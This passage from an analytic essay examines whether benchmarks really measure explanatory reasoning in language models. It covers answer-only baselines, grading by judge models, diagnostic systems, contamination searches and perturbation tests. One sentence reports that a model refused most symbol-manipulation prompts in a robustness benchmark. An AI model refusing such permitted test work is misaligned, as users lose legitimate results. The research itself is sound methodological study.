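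The standard check is an answer-only baseline, in which the model sees the options but not the question. Bhagavatula and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on different parts of the ART questions:

| What BERT saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The two hypotheses only | 59.5% |
| The hypotheses and the first observation | 63.5% |
| The hypotheses and the second observation | 66.6% |
| Everything | 68.6% |
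| People, who saw everything | 91.4% |

Guessing gives 50%, and BERT kept about half of its advantage over guessing when it saw neither observation. When it saw the end of the story but not the beginning, it came within two points of its full score. Answering a question like Carl's requires both observations, but BERT's total score is little evidence that it was combining them.

The team measured these figures after trying to remove the artefacts with adversarial filtering, a method that SWAG had introduced. In SWAG's version, an algorithm splits the questions at random, trains a model on one part and has it answer the rest. It then replaces the wrong options that the model rejected easily with ones that fool it, and repeats this until the results settle. For ART, workers had written several right and wrong hypotheses for each story, and the algorithm kept a pair that BERT could not easily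 tell apart. This filtering lowered BERT's accuracy from over 88% to under 69%.

The team also tried filtering with GPT, OpenAI's first GPT model. GPT's score dropped from 80% to below 53%, but BERT still managed 72%. As Bhagavatula and colleagues acknowledge, filtering therefore mainly removes the cues that the model used to filter relies on. They took the smaller drop in the other model's score as a reasonable sign, though no guarantee, that ART would stay hard for future models. However, it did not stay hard for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 94% in AbductionBench. That could be because newer models reason better or because they pick up cues that BERT missed.

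Du and colleagues filtered e-CARE in the same way. Without the premise, three early models scored between 54% and 56%, and the team concluded that a model must understand the causal link to answer correctly. That conclusion is too strong, because the result shows only that those three models found few cues. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave later language models only the options from several multiple-choice benchmarks, with a few examples and no further training. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer, and larger models tended to do better.

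A good score from the answer options alone does not always mean that a test is broken. In *CODAH* (2019), a set of common-sense questions with four options each, BERT got 52% right without the questions. But in one of the wrong options, a character picks up his phone to tell his mother that he doesn't have his phone. A reader needs common sense to reject that option, even though the question isn't necessary. Testers need to know how much the evidence adds to a model's score. AbductionBench ran its one-step tasks with two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one asking for written reasoning first. Both included the observations, so the results don't show how much the evidence adds for current models.

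ART's answer key is also imperfect. *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?* (2023) argues that some of its labels, such as the one for a story in which Ron loses his job for insubordination, depend on annotators' assumptions that the question never states. A majority vote of three people agreed with the key 91.4% of the time. A model that scores higher than that may only have learned the annotators' habits, and the public training set has about 170,000 examples to learn them from.

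### AbductionBench and Jev

Salimi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, two mid-sized open models (Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) and four much smaller Gemma and Qwen models. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are not an upper limit on what AI can do. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average, 60% when answering directly. On the single-answer version of ART, the average across models and prompts was 84.5%. Models did far worse on tasks that required them to gather their own evidence. The best model diagnosed only 10% of the faults in a simulated cloud-computing system, and half the models diagnosed none.

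Small changes in format also affected accuracy. When the prompt allowed more than one correct option, accuracy fell by 10.6 points on average, and by about 28 for the smallest model. If both options might be right, a model has to decide whether each is good enough by itself, not just which is better. This is closer to what Musgrave and Lipton asked for.

The most revealing result came from a system that is not a language model. Jev, made by the company TypeSafe AI, takes a question with fixed options and returns a choice and a probability for each option. It writes no text, and TypeSafe AI has not published its architecture or training data. The company calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, automatic judgement. These are its scores beside the best language-model result on each task:

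| Task | Jev | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| ART, one answer | 86.7% | 94.0% |
| True Detective | 36.0% | 73.3% |
| DiagnosisArena (clinical cases) | 50.7% | 74.7% |

Each system answered the same 50 ART questions three times. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 88.0% when it answered directly, and Jev got two fewer answers right out of 150. With only 50 questions, chance could move either score by about nine points, so the two are indistinguishable. Luna scored 93.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first, but that gap is also within the margin of error. The gap on True Detective is far too large to be due to chance.

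If Jev answers without comparing explanations, it can stand in for the retriever in the likelihood ratio. For ART, the ratio between Luna and Jev is 0.880/0.867, or about 1.015, so one correct answer raises the probability that a system is comparing explanations from 50% to 50.4%. For True Detective, the ratio between the best language model and Jev is 0.733/0.360, or about 2, so one correct answer raises that probability from 50% to 67%. On these figures, ART is nearly useless for telling the two kinds of system apart.

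But this supposition may be wrong. A system that gives each option a probability may well compare them, and a fast answer isn't necessarily a shallow one, as the experienced mechanic shows. TypeSafe AI may also have trained Jev on ART, which has been public for years. The result is safest read as a finding about the task: a system can score in the high eighties on ART without writing out any reasoning. True Detective separates the systems better, but its puzzles are much longer. Jev could fail them because it handles long texts badly, in which case the gap would partly measure reading capacity. Testing it on a short puzzle with as many interacting clues would help show whether length is the cause.

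### Writing an explanation and marking it

Models do worse when they have to write their own hypotheses than when they choose from a given set. In AbductionBench, the average score on ART drops from 84.5% when models choose to 38.2% when they write, and on e-CARE it drops from 82.8% to 47.5%. In their April 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues found the clearest gap in DDXPlus, a set of medical cases. GPT-5.4 put the right disease in its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked a given list, but 63.0% of the time when it had to name the diseases itself.

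The DDXPlus comparison is the fairest of these because both versions are scored on whether the right disease is in the top three. In AbductionBench, a program checks the choices, while another language model, gpt-oss-120b, grades most of the written explanations by comparing each with a single reference and giving it one point or none. Under its instructions, an answer that names a different cause scores zero, and so does one that hedges. If the reference is that a thief wrecked Jenny's house, the answer that a raccoon came through the window scores zero, and so does the answer that it was probably an intruder of some kind. Yet the second answer keeps to what the rival explanations agree on, as Dellsén recommends.

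The survey instead measured how often a model's explanation for ART was judged better than the human reference, and GPT-5.4's was preferred 71.3% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with AbductionBench's average of 38.2% unless many good explanations differ from the reference. Marking cannot explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different models and AbductionBench's average includes some very small ones. But AbductionBench gives an explanation zero if it names a different cause from the reference, even if the explanation is better, so some of the models' apparent weakness in generating hypotheses comes from the marking. Salimi and colleagues checked samples of the judge's decisions by hand but did not systematically study its accuracy.

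Older automatic measures have a cruder version of the same problem. BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences, scored ART's human-written explanations at only 8.25 out of 100, although human judges accepted 96% of them. The choice of measure also changes which model ranks first. In the survey, DeepSeek-V3.2's explanations for UNcommonsense were closest in meaning to the references, but GPT-5.4's won far more of the direct comparisons with human ones.

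### Scoring the explanation itself

A reference answer is unnecessary if a good explanation has features that a program can measure. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, built IBE-Eval on that idea. They took questions with two possible causes or effects, from e-CARE and an older set called COPA, and told a model to write an explanation for each option as a chain of if–then steps. IBE-Eval then scores four features of the text:

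| Feature | How the program measures it |
|---|---|
| Consistency | It translates the steps into Prolog, a logic programming language, and checks whether the conclusion follows |
| Parsimony | It counts the rules in that proof, and the nouns that appear in the explanation but not in the question |
| Coherence | A separate language model rates how strongly each "if" supports its "then", and the program averages the ratings |
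| Uncertainty | Another model rates how much the wording hedges |

A formula fitted to a small set of examples combines the features into one score for each option and picks the option with the higher score. It was correct up to 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models that wrote the explanations, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are old, but one finding still matters for test design. Consistency alone was right only 51–55% of the time, because the models also wrote logically valid explanations for the wrong options. A fluent, valid argument for an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used that argument to reach the answer.

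Hedging was the best single predictor, but how much a model hedges can depend on how familiar an explanation is. Suppose a model's training data contains many statements that cold weather drains batteries and none that it breaks starter motors. If the model is told to defend each explanation in turn, it may write "this could possibly" only for the starter. IBE-Eval would then select the battery explanation, and the text would look as if someone had compared the two.

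IBE-Eval has a more basic problem as a test of inference. The model being tested only writes arguments on request, and the program makes the choice. The program also scores each explanation separately, so the score for one doesn't change when a stronger rival replaces the other. The comparison that Harman required is reduced to checking which of two scores is higher. Dalal and colleagues describe the language model as a device for producing conjectures that others can criticise, which fairly describes what their experiment tests. IBE-Eval could still be useful for checking explanations, whatever process wrote them.

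e-CARE has its own measure of explanation quality, which shows how easily association can creep back in. For a cause C, an effect E and an explanation X, the score is

$$\text{CEQ}=\max\left[cs(C+X,\,E),\;cs(C,\,E+X)\right]-cs(C,\,E)$$

Here cs is the "causal strength" between two pieces of text, and the plus sign means joining texts. A good explanation should make the link between cause and effect look stronger. But Du and colleagues calculate causal strength from how often pairs of words occur together in a large body of text, so words that commonly appear near "fire" and "burnt" can raise the score of an explanation that contains nothing true about copper.

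### Diagnosis by a panel of one model

Medical cases come closer to explanatory reasoning in practice, because a doctor has to decide what to find out. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that starts with little information about a patient and must ask questions and order tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that the comparison did not include specialists, who would normally handle such cases.

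MAI-DxO has a single language model play five roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and reorders it as results come in. Another picks tests, avoiding any whose result would fit the leading diagnoses equally well. A third looks for evidence against the top diagnosis, and the other two monitor costs and check the work. The design builds in the comparison and revision that most benchmarks are meant to detect. In the scurvy case, GPT-5 working alone concentrated on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the bypass and the lack of fruit.

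Retrieval is hard to rule out on the 304 hard cases because the journal prints each case with its solution. Making a model ask for the findings doesn't prevent retrieval, since a model that recognises a case from the opening summary can order the right tests from memory. If the scurvy case was in GPT-5's training data, the model's failure on it suggests that exposure to a case doesn't guarantee recall. Comparing the same model with and without the five roles helps control for exposure, since the training data is the same. But 凤凰网 reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from better underlying models. Exposure to the cases could matter most for that part of the gain, because newer models have usually been trained on more recent text as well.

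Microsoft's second set of cases provides a partial check on whether MAI-DxO was recalling published solutions. These are more typical cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency-department records, and have no journal articles behind them. MAI-DxO scored 80% on them and physicians 47%. If recall had produced most of the system's 83% on the journal cases, its score should have fallen steeply, but it fell only three points. However, the emergency cases were probably easier, since physicians scored 11 points higher on them than on the journal cases, and that could hide some of the loss. Scores on journal cases published after each model's training cutoff would be more informative.

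Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found similar evidence when they gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of actual emergency patients at several points between arrival and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Hospital records are much less likely than journal cases to be in a model's training data, so this result is evidence against recall of a particular case. It is weaker evidence against association, because the records are still full of common patterns.

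### Which requirements the tests touch

In the table below, "direct" means a model without the ability would lose marks. "Indirect" means the task calls for the ability, but a model could score well without it.

| Test | Generation | Comparison | Explanatory quality | Revision | Withholding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART, choosing | No | Indirect | Indirect | No | No | No |
| ART, writing | Direct | No | Indirect | No | No | No |
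| e-CARE, choosing | No | Indirect | Indirect | No | No | Indirect |
| UNcommonsense | Direct | No | Indirect | No | No | No |
| True Detective | No | Indirect | Indirect | No | No | No |
| MuSR murder mysteries | No | Indirect | Indirect | No | No | No |
| DDXPlus, ranking a list | No | Indirect | Indirect | No | No | No |
| IBE-Eval | No | No | Indirect | No | No | No |
| MAI-DxO's cases | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect | No | Indirect |

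MAI-DxO's cases involve prediction because choosing a useful diagnostic test means working out what each diagnosis implies about the result. None of the benchmarks gives credit for withholding an answer. Du and colleagues let the people who checked the e-CARE questions answer "None of the above", but the models had to choose one of the two options.

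## Searching training data for the answers

The answers to any published benchmark, like those to Microsoft's journal cases, may have been in a model's training data. Anyone with access to that data can search it for the answers, but everyone else has to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on a question.

### Four ways to look for contamination

The simplest method is to search for shared runs of words, called n-grams. A program lists every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in a test question and checks whether any occurs in the training data. This catches exact copies reliably. In *No Memorization, No Detection* (2026), the experimenters planted test questions in the training data, and word overlap separated them perfectly from the rest. But rewording a question breaks up the runs. The version with a van on a frosty driveway shares almost none with the car puzzle. *Silicon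 Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can remain after developers remove exact copies, including fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data.

A membership test needs the model but not its training data. It uses the probability that the model assigns to each token of a text. Training on a text raises these probabilities, so unusually high ones are a sign that the model was trained on it. One common version, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens, since training should make even those more probable.

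*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 membership tests on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. The seen and unseen texts were matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. Given one seen and one unseen text, the best tests picked the seen one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. School mathematics problems were much easier to detect, and the better tests averaged 88% on one well-known set. Without the matching, results rose by as much as 42 points or fell by as much as 31. An apparent sign of exposure may therefore reflect a text's date or subject.

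Pooling weak signals from a whole benchmark still often gives the wrong answer. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three pooled methods on 25 models, and they were right in 201 of 335 cases. One method worked well when testers had comparable questions that the model had certainly never seen, but these can be hard to find. Another, CoDeC, checks whether showing a model other items from the same dataset makes a text easier to predict. Doing so usually helps with unfamiliar text and can interfere with memorised text. CoDeC gave high contamination scores both to data the models had trained on and to held-out data of the same kind, so it seems to detect familiarity with a type of text better than exposure to particular items.

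Testers can also hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, tell the model which option is right and ask it to fill in the hidden one. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six older models this way, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They used 513 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In a second task, they hid a long word in the question itself. They counted a question as contaminated if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option or the exact missing word, and on average they flagged 72.5% of the questions.

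That figure is weak evidence of contamination, because Reddy and Karmakar did not run the same test on questions the models could not have seen. If a tester hid "an empty tank" in the car puzzle, a model that had never seen the quiz might still guess it, since the question mentions the fuel gauge. Language models are also trained to do something close to filling in a missing word from its context, so random guessing is the wrong comparison. Exact reproduction of a wrong option is better evidence, and it happened 14.2% of the time.

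DeepSeek-R1 reproduced at least half of the hidden option in 76.6% of cases but, oddly, never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it had memorised the content of the questions without their wording. A scoring fault could produce the same pattern, for instance if the program compared an entire long reply with a short hidden phrase. The model also answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options, which also suggests such a fault.

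The remaining method searches by meaning and requires the training data. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A program finds the training passages closest to each test question, and a language model then judges whether each match is equivalent to the question. This check is necessary because two passages can share a topic but not a solution. A story about a car with a frozen door lock may resemble the car puzzle but would not help solve it.

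### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used embedding search to look for copies of four benchmarks in Olmo 3's training data, which its developers also publish. The benchmarks were MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) and MuSR's murder mysteries. The search covered a random 1% of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text.

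For each test item in the two programming benchmarks, a version of Google's Gemini 3 judged the 100 closest matches from each of five training datasets, and a stronger version rechecked the pairs the first one accepted. This search found at least one semantic duplicate, a differently worded item that teaches the solution, for every MBPP item and 76% of the CodeForces items. The team then applied the filters that several developers have described for removing test questions from training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

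Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some true matches. False matches, however, raise the figures. The team labelled 190 pairs by hand and found that the first judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. A test item counts as duplicated if the judge accepts even one of its pairs. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, independently of each other, an item with 100 such pairs would have a 63% chance of at least one false match. The 76% figure therefore depends heavily on the second judge's accuracy.

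The definition of a duplicate is also broad. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, and its match in the training data is another program that flattens nested lists. Any Python course might include such a program, so having seen one is close to the background knowledge that a fair test should allow. ZebraLogic is a clearer case of duplication, since at least 49.5% of its test items appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

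### Training on copies of murder mysteries

MuSR is the only one of the four benchmarks that involves explaining a set of observations. The team found no copies of it, or even similar problems, in the data they searched, so they made their own. They split its 250 murder mysteries in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of one half, with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some copies were exact. Others kept the underlying logic but told a new story, or also changed the facts about the innocent suspect. These are the main results:

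| Fine-tuning data | MuSR items with copies | MuSR items without copies | True Detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Same logic, new story | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| New story, innocent suspect's facts changed | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |

Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Recalling answers cannot explain the rise on mysteries that had no copies in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have learned something about how to solve MuSR problems in general. It may have got better at checking each suspect for means, motive and opportunity, which would help on every item without any comparison of explanations. Dropping the contaminated questions and recalculating the score, a common remedy for contamination, would not work here because the score on the remaining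 questions would be just as inflated.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gains extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that the gains stop there is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on True Detective, where guessing gives about 24%, and a test that hard may not detect an improvement in reasoning. A control on which the model started at 50% would have been more informative. The other benchmarks fit the pattern poorly. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a related programming test, from 55% to 67%. Training on reworded copies of ZebraLogic barely helped, and one kind lowered accuracy by more than eight points.

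The team also estimated the effect of contamination at a realistic rate. From the MBPP search, they calculated that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They mixed semantic duplicates of half of MuSR into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate and trained three models, each with a clean version for comparison. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated versions scored 10 to 11 points higher on the mysteries that had no duplicates in the training data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth pass and the tenth. Another model, Qwen3-8B, also improved modestly on True Detective, so its gains may have been less shallow. The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose exercises are common programming tasks, so the experiment shows what would happen if people copied and adapted MuSR as often.

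### What models draw on when they reason

Finding an answer in the training data does not show that a model used it. Influence functions address this by estimating how much a particular training document contributed to a particular output. The direct way to find out would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare the results, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. An influence function approximates the effect:

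$$\mathcal{I}_f(x)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, f measures how probable the model makes the answer, and L is the model's error in predicting document x. The first term gives the direction that would make the answer more probable, and the last gives the direction in which training on the document moves the weights. H describes how the total training error curves around the current weights, which determines how far one document can move them. The score is high when training on the document makes the answer more probable.

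Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematics problems. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Answers to the mathematics problems appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger.

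The most influential documents for the mathematics problems often showed how to do the calculation. The 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for finding the slope of a line for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger model. Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Some solutions were in the sample but had little influence. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the team found intermediate steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents outside the 500 most influential.

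Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models did not solve these problems by anything like retrieval. They acknowledge that they searched only a sample of the training data, 2.5 billion tokens, and could have missed influential documents containing the answers, though they think this unlikely for such simple sums. The finding is harder to apply to explanations. If a model answered the car puzzle by recalling the forum post about the van, that post should have a large influence on the answer. But a model that only associated cold mornings with batteries would draw a little from thousands of documents, as a model that reasoned might. Broadly spread influence therefore suggests that the model didn't copy from one source, but it doesn't show that the model compared explanations.

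An experimenter can also change the training data and measure the effect directly, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with MuSR. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues did this in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026) to find out what helps a model propose things that are true but absent from its training data. They start from a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Facts that appear only once in training data likewise indicate how much the data has left out.

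Kalai and Vempala had used this rule in 2024 to argue that a model whose probabilities are well calibrated must produce falsehoods at about the rate of such one-off facts, or more often. Uzunoglu and colleagues add that some unseen statements are plausible enough to be worth guessing. If each of these has a probability between α and β of being true, then

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\;\le\;\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected false guesses}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

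For example, if every plausible candidate has a one-in-four chance of being true, the model should make three false guesses for each discovery. The paper also derives upper and lower limits on the rate of discovery, both of which rise with the share of facts seen once.

To test this, they gave models a material's elements, its desired properties and a description of its crystal structure with the elements' identities removed, and asked for the exact formula. The test materials entered a public database after the models' training cutoffs and after the database version used for fine-tuning. In this experiment, "seen once" means that a combination of elements appeared once in the fine-tuning data. As the share of such examples rose from zero to 100%, the success rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with 16 tries per material, rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. A similar experiment with edits to DNA sequences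 showed the same trend. The trend persisted when they held the variety of element combinations constant, but disappeared when they trained on the same materials data three or five times.

If the dates are right, the models could not have retrieved these formulas, but the experiment provides little evidence about explanatory reasoning. When the best-performing version of gpt-oss-20b received only the list of elements, it still found 13.9% of the formulas within 16 tries, half its usual rate. Knowing which elements tend to combine in which proportions may be enough for that. The model also succeeds if any of its 16 tries is correct, so it doesn't have to choose among them.

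The theory also fits the main result less well than the trend suggests. It predicts that a model trained on more one-off facts will give answers outside its training data more often. On the new materials, 98–99% of the model's proposals were already outside the fine-tuning data, whatever the share of one-off examples, so the gain came from better guesses. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the older and newer materials. On held-out materials from the older database, discoveries and false guesses rose together, as the theory predicts.

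### Why a clean search cannot prove absence

A search can miss copies of a question if it covers only part of the training data. If ten copies were scattered at random through a training corpus, a 1% sample would miss all of them 90% of the time. The corpus would need to contain about 300 copies for the sample to have a 95% chance of including one. A few dozen copies of a MuSR question could therefore easily be in the 99% of Olmo 3's pre-training data that nobody searched. Even a full search would find a copy only if the embedding model ranked it highly and the judge recognised it.

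Membership tests have a similar problem, as Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain. "No evidence of contamination" can mean that a benchmark is clean or that the test was too weak to tell. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of success, they estimate the smallest contaminated fraction it can detect as

$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

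where m is the number of questions and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best tests in the OLMo 2 study have an e of about 0.66. On MuSR's 250 mysteries, such a test would probably miss contamination of fewer than about 60. This is only a rough figure, because Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable at the small sample sizes it tends to recommend. In their own experiments, paraphrased copies left a weaker trace than exact ones. If exposure leaves no trace in a model's behaviour, no behavioural test can find it.

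When a model's training data is secret, outsiders can study only its behaviour, and commercial services reveal few or none of the probabilities that most membership tests need. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapts CoDeC's idea to work from a model's output alone. On 11 models with known training data, the method ranked a dataset seen in training above an unseen one about 95% of the time. However, the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so their date may have helped the method tell them apart. Lau and colleagues describe their results on closed commercial models as mainly exploratory.

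Developers can search their own data, but outsiders have to trust both the search and its definition of contamination. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of compact language models, describes one such search. The developers checked the pre-training data for shared five-word runs but used embedding search only on the fine-tuning data, so they could have missed reworded copies in the pre-training data. They also didn't count examples that were related to a test item but written independently. Their definition would therefore exclude most programs for flattening a list, which Spiesberger and colleagues would count as contamination. Both definitions are defensible, but only someone with the data can redo the count using the other one.

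Spiesberger and colleagues could find the ZebraLogic answers in Olmo 3's training data because that data is public, and the Olmo team has since corrected the error. They warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since that would penalise its developers for their openness. If a closed developer made the same mistake, outsiders would see the higher score but could not search the training data for the cause.

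## Altering known problems to see whether the answer follows

A tester who cannot search a model's training data can still change a familiar problem and check whether the answer changes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain the logic of this test in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. If an edit changes the meaning of a question, a model that works out its answers should give a new one, while a model that recalls them may repeat the old one. Changing only the wording should not affect the answer of a model that works it out, but may cause a model that depends on the exact text to fail.

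### Four versions of the car puzzle

To change the evidence in the car puzzle, a tester writes that the headlights are bright and stay bright while the driver turns the key, which makes a failed starter the best explanation. To change the wording, the tester turns the car into a van on a frosty driveway whose lamps barely glow. If the battery stays at option (b), each route to an answer predicts the following:

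| Route | Original | New wording | New evidence | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Battery | No stored answer | Battery | No stored answer |
| Recall of a near copy | Battery | Battery | Battery | Battery |
| Familiar pattern | Battery | Battery | Battery | Battery |
| Surface cue: (b) is usually right | Battery | Battery | Battery | Battery |
| Comparison of explanations | Battery | Battery | Starter | Starter |

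Rewording a problem detects only verbatim recall, so a good score on paraphrases is weak evidence of reasoning. Changing the evidence in the problem is more informative, because none of the four shortcuts gives a model a reason to change its answer to the starter.

A model might also change its answer in response to any unfamiliar sentence, and the paraphrases help to detect this. Suppose a model changes its answer after 30% of all edits, regardless of their meaning. It will seem responsive to the evidence 30% of the time, but it will also abandon a correct answer after 30% of paraphrases, so the difference between the two rates is zero. For a model that always compares the explanations correctly, the difference is 100 percentage points.

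### Early tests and newer models

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, models had to add in base 9, where 35 + 46 makes 82, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

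GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, alters school mathematics problems. According to *Reason from Future* (2025), it swaps names and quantities, and its harder versions add one or two conditions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. Some of the smaller drops have not been reproduced. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) compares the original results for 15 small models with a rerun. Google's Gemma 7B originally fell from 50% to 25.6% on the altered problems, but in the rerun it fell from 48% to 47.7%. All 15 models still did worse on the altered problems, though nine of the drops were five points or less.

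The strongest models now lose little on many such tests. In the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which distorts the text of mathematics problems, GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, and refusals aren't evidence of recall. Some distortions also make the text hard to read. Gemini scored 99% on one set of problems when the text snaked horizontally and 65% when it snaked vertically. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that even typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score on PIQA, a set of everyday physical questions, from 95% to 79%.

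### Changing one number

Liu and colleagues were studying "latent reasoning", in which a model reaches an answer without writing out the steps. They used school mathematics problems in 11 languages and kept only those that a model solved at least once in ten attempts with no reasoning trace. The model could have calculated these answers internally or recalled them. To find out which, the team either changed one number or reworded the problem. These are the English results for the largest of their three main models, which has 32 billion weights:

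| Edit and measure | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| One number changed: model gives the old answer | 32% | 20% |
| Problem reworded: model gives the correct answer | 81% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised some answers but mostly recalculated. The 32% probably overstates recall, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged and the models had ten attempts at each question. If each attempt had a 4% chance of producing the old answer by mistake, that answer would appear at least once in ten independent attempts 34% of the time.

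But avoiding the old answer doesn't prove that a model recalculated, since a model that produced random numbers would avoid it too. The test should also count how often the model gave the correct new answer. The paraphrase result also needs a control. The team selected questions that a model had solved at least once in ten attempts, and the model would probably miss some of them on a second run even with the same wording. Rerunning the original questions would show how much of the 19% failure rate came from rewording.

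Counting how often a model gives the old answer is still useful, because different mistakes point to different causes. A model that repeats the old answer after the evidence has changed may be recalling it, whereas a new wrong answer could mean that the problem was hard. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave small models rules that contradicted known facts. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. Based partly on the models' reasoning traces, the study attributes the fall to models reciting what they had memorised.

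### Deleting an example the answer depends on

A tester can also remove evidence and see whether the model still gives the published answer. Majmudar and Filatova (2026) did this in *Load-Bearing Context* with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules that account for them and translate new sentences. The task is close to explanatory reasoning, with a grammar as the hypothesis.

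Their Question Damage Score measures how much depends on each example:

$$D_Q(j)=\text{number of questions that need a word found only in example } j$$

A program deletes the example with the highest score. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example has a score above zero, so the deletion should make at least one question unanswerable. The models were instructed to use only the information in the puzzle and to write "N/A" if they could not answer.

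| Model | Original puzzles | Key example deleted | All examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 66.2% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.6% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 29.3% | 15.1% |

The small drops in the middle column are hard to interpret because most questions in a puzzle don't depend on the deleted example. Accuracy on only the questions that do would be a better measure. The last column is stronger evidence that the models were using knowledge from outside the puzzles, since they had almost nothing left to reason from.

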